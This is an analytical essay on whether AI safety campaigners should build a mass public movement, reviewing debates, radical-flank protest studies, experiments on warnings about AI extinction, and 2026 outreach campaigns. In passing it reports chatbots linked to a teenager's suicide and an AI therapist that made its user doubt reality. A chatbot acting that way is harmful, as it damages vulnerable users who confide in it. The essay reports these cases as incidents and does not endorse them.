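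Leicht is right that the lack of a yardstick is a serious problem. His argument that demands go out of date is weaker against the groups he had in mind. He writes that AI safety has no overarching goal as ambitious as Britain leaving the European Union, but MIRI and PauseAI have one, which is to stop companies from building more powerful systems. That demand doesn't become obsolete when companies change how they train their models, although the 2023 letter's reference to GPT-4 quickly became outdated. Many people in AI safety separately object that a halt is the wrong demand.

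The risk that poorly informed activists would take over is harder to dismiss. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor grasp of the subject would overwhelm an alliance with other opponents of AI. He said the two sides could not agree on data centres' water use, for example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, replied that specialists underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects, and that some are rude about it.

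MIRI's experience in 2023 supports Rogers a little, since MIRI found that many non-specialists reacted to the risk quite reasonably. But MIRI based this on the responses it happened to see, some of which came from people who had chosen to read or listen to a long warning about extinction and were probably more patient than the average voter.

### A remote danger

People tend to worry about things that affect their daily lives, and from this *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* infers that most voters will care about extinction only after AI has done severe and obvious harm, which may be too late. The post quotes Toby Ord's argument that pandemics and asteroids come in all sizes, so people are likely to experience a moderately bad one before the worst one, whereas a catastrophe from misaligned AI could be all or nothing. In that case, a strategy that depends on public alarm would work mainly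 if AI became dangerous gradually.

Thane Ruthenis, an advocate of mass outreach, disagrees. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), he points out that the public easily understood the news early that year that an asteroid had a 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The comparison shows that people can understand a rare future disaster, but not that they would vote on the basis of one, and an asteroid is much easier to explain than misaligned software. Ruthenis acknowledges this difficulty, writing that most people think of AI as a chatbot running on code that somebody wrote by hand and fully controls.

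The mass-movement post admits that officials also respond more readily to present dangers than to future ones. The remoteness of the risk is therefore a problem for lobbyists as well as a reason to prefer them.

### Lobbying and pressure from voters

The last main argument for concentrating on officials is speed. A campaigner can meet a minister much sooner than she can change the minds of millions of voters, which matters if AGI may be only a few years away. People working inside government and regulatory bodies achieved a lot in a short time. Transformer's list of their achievements includes the American executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and requirements on testing and transparency in the EU's AI Act of 2024.

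These gains also show the weakness of the approach. Trump cancelled the executive order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Strong public support might not have saved either, but politicians risk little by abandoning a policy few voters have heard of.

Advocates of mass outreach go further and claim that officials won't do enough unless voters push them. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* answers that governments handle some risks well without popular demand, and that most concrete AI policies up to then, including limits on exporting advanced chips, owed little to voters. This is a good reply to the claim that officials never act without public pressure, but it is less convincing for the policies MIRI wants. Export controls fitted what the national security establishment already wanted, while a worldwide halt would cost powerful companies a lot of money,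 and those companies can afford to spend on elections.

Leicht accepts that voters matter but thinks organising them could waste their influence. In his account, the senators rejected the ban on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was spontaneous. Politicians treat 5,000 angry people as a sign that many others feel the same, which matters more to them than the 5,000 votes. If a few wealthy donors paid to assemble those people, the sign means less, and opponents can call the campaign astroturf, or fake grassroots support. He adds that senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking who funded AI safety groups and dismissing input from them.

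Leicht's argument is a good reason for campaigners to be open about their funding, but a weaker reason not to organise at all. Many large movements have paid staff and donors, and politicians can commission a poll to check whether a campaign reflects wider opinion. Leicht himself suggests organising narrower groups, such as artists worried about copyright or young people worried about sexual images of children, and these groups would also need funding.

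### A say in the decision

Some people think the public should hear about the risk whether or not telling them helps. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, people who protest about AI don't want corporations and investors to be the only ones deciding their future. Trazzi similarly told Transformer that his job was less to convince people than to tell them they had a voice.

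This argument is different because evidence that publicity backfires wouldn't refute it. If a company were storing explosives under a town, the residents would have a right to know, even if some of them then proposed a foolish law. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* answers only a narrower claim, that awareness would make AI policy more transparent. Its author values transparency but doubts that it would lead to much accountability if voters don't care about the risk. That may be true, but voters need to hear about the risk before they can care about it.

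A right to know also constrains campaigners, who must tell people how uncertain the experts are, even if that weakens their slogan. It is a much clearer argument for informing the public than for building a movement with a fixed demand.

### Ruthenis on how campaigners went about it

Ruthenis agreed that campaigners should turn to the public but thought they had barely done so. He said they had aimed at AI researchers, American policymakers and people who already argued about AI online. He thought that by February 2025 nearly everyone in these groups had made up their minds. He distinguished persuasion, which tries to change beliefs, from framing, which changes how much weight people give to the beliefs they have. Citing research on public opinion, he argued that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and works best the first time, because a failed attempt teaches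 them just enough to resist the next one.

He therefore worried about bad first impressions. He criticised a popular account on X for calling AI models "shoggoths", after monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, without explaining the word. He thought the account was building an echo chamber of frightened fans. He wanted campaigners to reach ordinary people through comedians, newspapers and podcasts with broad audiences, and suggested asking who would control a superintelligence if anyone could. He admitted he had no detailed plan.

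His claim that researchers and officials were a lost cause is probably too strong. One reader replied that AI researchers revise their views all the time as evidence comes in. *The bottleneck is political will not research*, a post from July 2026, makes nearly the opposite claim about officials. The post estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. That estimate is a guess, but the post also reports that only one of the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover". If that is at all representative, people pursuing the experts-first strategy still have plenty of work to do.

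Another reader described a problem with Ruthenis's preferred audience. Many office workers dislike AI because their boss makes them use AI tools that don't work and then blames them for the results. That dislike might help a campaign against AI, but a campaigner who tells these workers that AI is improving rapidly sounds like their boss.

Ruthenis criticized protests most. He thought of them as a cascade in which each person joins once enough others have. To take an invented example, suppose 30 people will protest regardless of turnout, another 20 will come if at least 30 came last time, and another 200 will come if at least 60 did. The first protest attracts 30 people, and every later one attracts 50, because the last group never sees a crowd of 60. If publicity persuades ten more people to come regardless, the protests grow from 40 to 60 to 260. Ruthenis concluded that campaigners should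 raise awareness first, because otherwise most people would first hear about existential risk from "those crazy fringe protestors".

A PauseAI organiser objected that he had no evidence for a backlash, and that big protests only grow out of small ones. Other readers gave counterexamples, including the campaign against a railway station in Stuttgart, which they remembered as large almost from the start. But someone pointed out that southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest to build on. The organiser also reported that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40, though protests had spread to more cities. The cascade model predicts flat attendance when too few people are ready to join, but flat attendance isn't evidence of whether the protests put anyone off.

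The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which has tried to inform the public since 2021, took a middle position. He agreed that protests would not really work until more people knew about the risk, but thought that groups such as PauseAI helped inform them. He also defended online publicity, because some interviews about the risk had been viewed millions of times.

### What the historical comparisons show

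Both sides relied heavily on historical comparisons, most often with climate change. In a 2023 passage quoted by Transformer, the writer Erik Hoel argued that the right response to climate change in 1970 would have been activism, not waiting for a complete plan, and that AI campaigners should copy the climate movement's "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Climate campaigners persuaded many people to care about a danger that lay mostly in the future, and *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* accepts this as a good counterexample.

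The climate comparison also supports the other side. Climate change became a party issue in the United States, and after more than 50 years governments are still doing far less than most experts recommend. Climate campaigners could also point to traffic fumes, floods and heatwaves. They had time to build a movement, and AI campaigners, by their own estimates, may not have that much time.

Both sides cite asteroids. The mass-movement post lists asteroids and biological weapons as risks that officials manage quietly, without public demand. But skluug had cited asteroids as a case in which disaster films helped build political support, so the public was involved, though no marches were needed. In any case, looking for asteroids is cheap and no industry profits from them. Biological weapons are not an encouraging example either, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then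 ran a huge secret programme.

The 2023 statement listed AI alongside nuclear war, so the campaigns against nuclear weapons are an obvious comparison, although neither Leicht nor Ruthenis discusses them. In June 1982, up to a million people demonstrated in New York for a freeze on nuclear arsenals. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed, because the new Soviet leader wanted to cut military spending. The anti-nuclear campaigners also had an advantage that AI campaigners lack, since everybody knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

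Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the campaign against slavery as a precedent. It defeated a trade central to the British economy, which shows that a popular movement can beat powerful commercial interests. But the campaign's founding committee met in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades. A campaign against superintelligence that took as long might well be too late.

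The mass-movement post cites the protests of 1968 as a warning, since some people blame them for the election of Richard Nixon. Leicht's warning is the campaign to leave the European Union. It united people with very different complaints behind one demand and won, but nobody could redirect its supporters to anything else.

People remember the movements that changed history and forget the hundreds that failed, so these famous examples can't show how likely a new movement is to succeed. They show only that a movement can make people care about distant dangers, and that it can also divide the public or take decades.

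### Whether radical groups hurt moderate ones

Leicht's warning about reputations is easier to check, because social scientists have studied the same question in other movements. He fears that protesters will make respectable AI safety organisations look like cranks. But the more extreme part of a movement, which researchers call its radical flank, could also make moderates look sensible in comparison.

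Extreme tactics usually hurt the movements that use them. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments on protests for animal rights, for Black Lives Matter and against Donald Trump. Blocking traffic, damaging property and similar actions got publicity but reduced support for the cause, because people identified less with the movement.

The best evidence that moderates can benefit from more radical groups is *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or used tactics such as blocking traffic and pouring animal blood over delivery trucks. Then everyone read the same description of a second, moderate group. Support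 for the moderate group averaged 5.25 among people who had read about the radical tactics and 5.01 among the others, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect was the same size in the second experiment, which was about climate groups.

That is a small gain, and the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Its support was 2.99 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it did not.

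Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's demand. When the group called for an end to all use of animals for food, instead of better conditions on farms, its support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, but support for the moderate group did not detectably change. MIRI combines a radical demand with conventional methods. If the result applies to AI, MIRI's bluntness may reduce its own support without much effect on support for more cautious organisations.

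A larger experiment found that extreme protests did not lead people to view a more moderate group more favourably. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports on a representative sample of 8,001 French people. They read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions caused larger falls.

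Smaller studies have had mixed results on whether disruptive protests reduce support for the cause as well as for the activists. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments by Nylund and colleagues with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Descriptions of blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they lowered support for the climate movement or for climate action. Even if the British participants were split evenly between two versions, the study could reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, so the French study is better evidence on this point.

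Studies of real protests give more mixed results. Just Stop Oil, a British group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in 2022, and researchers surveyed the public before and after. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate...*, an early summary of the results, reported that support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But in a sign of polarisation, greater awareness went with lower support for climate policies among people who had felt little connection with a moderate climate group. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Rogers, who defended mass movements to Transformer, was a co-author.

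The surveys had no comparison group that was shielded from news of the protests, so other events could have caused the rise. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against cutting Britain's net emissions to zero, but that its effect on support for the climate movement was more ambiguous.

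Most of this research is about blockades and vandalism, tactics AI campaigners have rarely used. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. The research would be more relevant if some activists became more extreme, which organisers can't fully prevent. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

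Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only if the public sees them as clearly separate. He doubts this would happen in AI safety, where protesters and policy experts may share donors. Participants in Simpson and colleagues' experiments read about two organisations with different names and no stated connection, so the experiments didn't test how people would react on learning that one donor funded both.

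## Experiments on warnings of AI catastrophe

People debating mass outreach confidently predicted how the public would react to hearing that AI might kill everyone. In most tests of such warnings so far, people rated the danger higher afterwards. Hou and colleagues' packet of warnings similarly made readers more pessimistic about AI. There is less evidence on whether warnings affect support for regulation, and very little on whether they lead people to act.

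Experiments on warnings of AI catastrophe are still a small part of research on attitudes to AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that 12.4% used survey experiments. They were surprised that hardly any of the empirical work dealt with AGI.

### Ten news items and an open question

The Existential Risk Observatory ran an early test in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports that 500 American and Dutch people each watched a video or read an article about the danger of AI catastrophe, with 50 people for each of ten items. The videos were a "last warning" from Elon Musk, a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie called "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E", and a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's fears. The articles came from CNBC, Salon, Vox, The Washington Post and two Dutch newspapers.

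Participants answered the same questions before and after. One question asked them to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most likely. This question did not mention AI, so anyone who named AI the first time had thought of it without prompting. Another question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century.

About 7% of participants named AI at the start. Afterwards, 40% named it for the first time or moved it up their list, with figures for individual items ranging from 26% to 64%. The average probability estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

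The 7% is relevant to the argument about film robots. In a discussion of *Paper summary* on LessWrong, a reader supposed that most people already knew about the risk under another name from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. The post's author replied that over 90% of participants had not mentioned AI, robots or anything similar, and had typically listed climate change, asteroids or pandemics. Decades of films about killer robots had apparently not led most people to list AI as a real danger, though the answers don't show whether they had dismissed the idea as science fiction or never considered it.

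The 40% figure is hard to interpret. People who have just watched a video about AI causing extinction may list "AI" as a cause of extinction because it is fresh in their minds. The study had no control group, and its scoring rule recorded only an increase or "no effect", which grouped people who became less worried with people who did not change. The average probability is a better measure because it takes decreases into account, but a few people who jump from 5% to 90% can raise it a lot.

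The Observatory also wanted the warnings to work. Otto describes the group as an advocate for reducing existential threats and says educating the public is imperative. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the study wasn't designed to detect whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

In this study, the warnings did not increase support for military involvement in AI development, a result relevant to the fear that outreach would encourage governments to race for powerful AI. Otto also reports that people who became more aware of the risk widely endorsed government regulation afterwards, but they may have held the same views before the warnings.

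### Whether the messenger matters

The CNN clip did especially well. One reader of Otto's post thought this was because people respect Hawking and don't see him as partisan. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, found that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. The CNBC article was mostly about Hawking, and its results were unremarkable.

Videos raised the probability estimate by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on only three videos, including the CNN clip, and others might have done worse than the articles.

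In April 2023 the group showed seven more items to 350 Americans, again 50 per item. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, an Economist item led 52% of its audience to name AI or rank it higher. The figure was 48% for items from CNBC and CNN and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, and about 30% for two Fox News items. Participants' concern, which they rated from 0 to 10, rose by 1.5 points after the Economist and CNN items, 0.9 after the Fox article and 0.7 after the Fox video.

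The researchers suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. But participants came from Prolific, and Peter Wildeford had warned under the first post that its users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Fox might be much more persuasive to people who watch it. The items also differed in content and length, which may explain the differences in persuasiveness instead of the logo. A better test would show the same text under different logos.

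Even within this study, the ranking depends on the measure. The Fox video produced the smallest rise in concern but raised the average estimate of the probability of extinction by about 8 points, as much as the Economist item. Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide ban raised it most, by 11 points. An article that the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, wrote with Roman Yampolskiy raised it by 4 points, near the bottom of the ranking. The Observatory published this unflattering result, which is some reassurance about its honesty.

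Yudkowsky's article did well, which counts against the view that blunt messages are bound to backfire. But this was only one article with 50 readers, and people who found it absurd had no obvious way to show that on these scales except by leaving their estimate unchanged.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The strongest evidence concerns the AI ethics researchers' complaint that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

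Hoes and Gilardi ran their first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants through Prolific but balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that all three sets sounded alike.

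Existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third, it was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested. (They had registered 69 in advance.)

Concern about present harms mostly didn't fall, though it should have if the headlines had distracted people. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points out of five. In the third, the increase was smaller and not significant after correction. Ratings of the likelihood of present harms also rose, but not significantly.

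The exception was how serious people thought the impact of present harms would be. In the second experiment, this rating fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. When the third experiment repeated the question, the rating rose by 0.11 points, a change well within chance. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. Hoes and Gilardi are right that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, but a small effect on this one measure remains possible.

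Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the two about equal in impact, although extinction would be far worse than job losses or misinformation. They may have rated everything near the top of the scale, or they may not have taken the existential outcomes literally.

Many safety advocates welcomed the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, objected to Hoes calling the existential worry "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. It also noted that the phrase suggests any bias she had was against the finding. That makes this evidence easier to trust than a campaign group's survey.

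The experiments count against one part of the distraction argument, the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about other dangers. But this result applies only to individual readers. People who rate several dangers on separate scales can worry about all of them, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave open whether existential risk crowds out other subjects in funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who made the distraction argument were often worried about these institutions.

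### A talk at Harvard

Five headlines are very little exposure. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard got about an hour. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues beforehand, including that language models might be easier to align than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

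*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes anonymous surveys given to attendees before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability, in one of seven ranges, that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper describes as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the shift sound bigger than it was, because 61% of people did not change their answer, 33% raised it and 7% lowered it, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

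People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

This pattern fits Ruthenis's claim that persuasion works best on people who are new to a subject. The four groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour with a specialist may have made some people realise how little they had known.

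The evidence that experts became less worried is very weak. The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, meaning that the data are four times as probable under the best-fitting hypothesis as under the hypothesis that people were equally likely to move up or down. Only two experts moved. Getting tails on both of two coin tosses would give the same ratio in favour of a coin that always lands on tails over a fair coin.

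For the whole audience, the ratio was 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. This overstates the evidence, because the researchers chose the hypothesis that fit best after seeing the data. A Bayes factor that treated every possible split between ups and downs as equally likely in advance would be about 590 to 1, which is still strong enough to rule out chance as the cause of the shift.

Something other than the argument might have changed people's answers. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, so people may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who were unimpressed left early or skipped the second, the measured increase is too large. The lack of a control group is less serious here than in a survey that spans several weeks, because outside news is unlikely to have changed people's minds within the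 hour. But a comparison audience at a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers shift when people simply answer the same question twice.

Self-selection limits the result in another way. These people chose to attend a talk about a book whose title says that everyone dies. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The survey is decent evidence that a good speaker can make an interested audience more worried, including its newcomers. It doesn't show how the same talk would affect people who hadn't chosen to hear it.

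### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Making people more worried is an odd goal in itself. One reader of *Paper summary* did not want success to mean that more people had "a new nightmare to stress them out". Another proposed asking people whether governments should fund research to make AI safer. The post's author replied that people can handle bad news and have a right to know it. Both sides may be right, but a campaign for regulation needs to find out whether worried people are more likely to support it.

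*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment from Johanna's Oxford master's degree. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the risks, one stressed promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

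The frightening article raised perceptions of existential risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of people who read the frightening article chose the highest level of risk, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest level.

Participants also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Average support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so one article may still increase support somewhat more than another.

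The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. This makes some sense, since a pause appeals to people who think the danger is severe, while a regulator appeals more to people who think regulation can work. Readers of the hopeful article did rate regulation as more effective.

Johanna also found that readers considered the frightening article less credible, which is close to the reaction that respectability-first advocates worried about. The lower credibility partly offset the effect of fear on perceived risk, but the frightening article still raised perceived risk more than the more believable articles did.

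These explanations are less certain than the main results because the experiment randomly assigned articles, not feelings or beliefs. People who felt afraid were more likely to support regulation, but nervous people may favour regulation anyway. Otto pointed out in a comment that each emotion was represented by a single article, so some other feature of that article could be responsible. Johanna warned readers to treat the results with caution because she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had only a summer for the work.

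A smaller study compared arguments instead of emotions. Wilson, who wants a mass movement, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts: a summary of experts' worries, an explanation of why machines take goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, and a story in which people gradually lose control. On average, readers of the story reported the most concern and the most support for federal regulation, and readers of the explanation reported the least of both. The differences between the texts were not statistically significant for either measure (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation).

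About four-fifths of readers reported more concern, and a similar share reported more support for regulation. But Wilson did not measure their views beforehand. He asked them afterward how the reading had changed their minds, which is a leading question to put to someone who has just read a warning. Twenty of the 100 readers were his friends and relatives.

He also misreads a medium effect size as evidence that the texts moderately increased concern. That statistic measures how much the four texts differed from each other, so it would have been zero if all four had raised everyone's concern by the same large amount. He would have needed a little over 200 people to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of the size he found.

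### Extinction compared with jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners mostly shouldn't talk about extinction. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, so the argument comes from supporters of mass outreach.

Researchers give three reasons why extinction might be a poor message. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and become defensive when reminded of them. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own experience.

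All of this comes from research on other topics, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. The experiments above don't fit the strongest version of the first reason, that reminders of death make most people reject the message. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and Johanna's frightening article raised the perceived risk, whereas rejection should have lowered it or left it unchanged. A weaker version, in which people accept the warning and then put it out of their minds, could still be true.

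In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and participants picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

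Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The clearest party difference was on weapons of mass destruction, a theme that appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about children did equally well however the researchers phrased them, and even people without children ranked the theme second.

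This method is good at showing which messages people prefer, because they can't call every message excellent, but it doesn't measure how much any message achieves. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition. Participants could prefer it to a message about extinction whether that message would persuade ten in 100 or none. There was also no control group, and people are poor judges of what will make them act. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared about jobs thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the threat to politics.

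Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about it. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. Better-written messages about extinction might also score higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that themes mattered more than phrasing.

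None of the six themes covers corporate power, unless inequality counts. The test also has no separate theme for loss of control. Many researchers consider that the more accurate description of the danger, and it doesn't require people to picture their own death.

The researchers support their ranking with Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even after the 2023 extinction statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when the press reported on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Searches are a weak sign of political interest, as the researchers concede, but at least people made them without a researcher watching.

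Even if the ranking is right, a campaign about jobs or children would help with existential risk only if it led to rules that also covered more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues think it could, because public anger after a suicide might lead to mandatory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. That seems at least as likely, since age limits address what parents are complaining about.

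### Concern, policy support and action

The table groups the main results by what the researchers measured. The rows use different scales and shouldn't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Sample | Treatment | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto | 500 Americans and Dutch, no control group | One of ten news items | Concern: probability of extinction from AI | 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 3,000 and 4,800 Americans, with control groups | Five existential headlines | Concern: AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 and +0.25 |
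| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk, no control group | Talk and discussion | Concern: probability of extinction or disempowerment | 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Johanna | 1,200 Americans, with a control group | Frightening, hopeful or mixed article | Policy: support for a federal AI regulator | Higher after all three, no significant difference between them |
| Wilson | 100 Americans, no control group | One of four explanations | Policy: self-reported change in support for regulation | About 80% more supportive, no significant difference between texts |
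| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans, no control group | 18 short messages | Action: which message would make them act | Jobs highest, extinction lowest |

Only Johanna's experiment compares support for a policy between people who read a warning and people who read nothing. It is a student project, but it has the right design, and it found higher support with every version of the warning.

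The only evidence about action is what people said they would do. People who read Johanna's frightening or hopeful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or discuss the risks in the next six months. She did not check whether they did. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, which comes closer to real behaviour, but their paper reports only ratings of risks and benefits.

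None of these researchers report contacting their participants again. They measured opinions within minutes or, at Harvard, at the end of the evening. Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects tend to last. If the same were true of warnings about AI, the average estimate in his study would have settled at around 17%.

The Observatory has instead put its open question to fresh groups of Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who named AI among three likely causes of extinction:

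- 7% in December 2022
- 12% in April 2023
- 15% in April 2024
- 24% in December 2025
- 34% later in 2026

With about 300 people in each survey, the latest increase of 10 points has a margin of error of about 7, so it is probably real. The surveys also avoid one problem with the group's experiments, in which people had just watched a video about AI. The title claims too much, since Prolific users don't represent the American public, and the group says that some answers were careless and that the 34% means little on its own. The group attributes the increase to a run of news about AI systems out of control and rapid progress in the technology. Without a comparison group, no one can say how much of the increase came from campaigners, journalists or people's own experience of AI.

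### Experts as an audience

Nearly all participants in these studies were ordinary adults rather than researchers or officials. The ten self-described experts at Harvard are too few to draw conclusions from. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a better design, randomly assigning AI experts to one of four readings. The first was a sober summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, and the second was a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third was an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies. The fourth, a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or extinction, served as the baseline.

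That is close to the old question of whether a respectable voice persuades experts better than a dramatic story. But the survey had only 111 experts, or about 28 per reading, so it could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger.

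## Mass campaigns and AI incidents in 2026

In 2026 AI safety groups began paying to reach people who don't read reports about AI. In February the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched an $8 million American advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, quotes one advert that asks whether children will still have the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and another that praises the hands that built America. None of the lines Combs quotes mentions extinction. A few months earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues had found that messages about jobs and children did best, and had recommended much the same approach. The campaign's supporters included Megan Garcia, whose son took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot.

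### Paying for an audience

Other groups paid people who already had viewers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, originally a Washington Post story from April 2026, gives figures for ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science series *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

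The comparison makes sponsorship look slightly more effective than it is, because *SciShow* has a large audience whatever it covers. ControlAI paid to choose the subject of one episode, not for the agreement of Hank Green, who runs the series. He told the newspaper that he took all points of view seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

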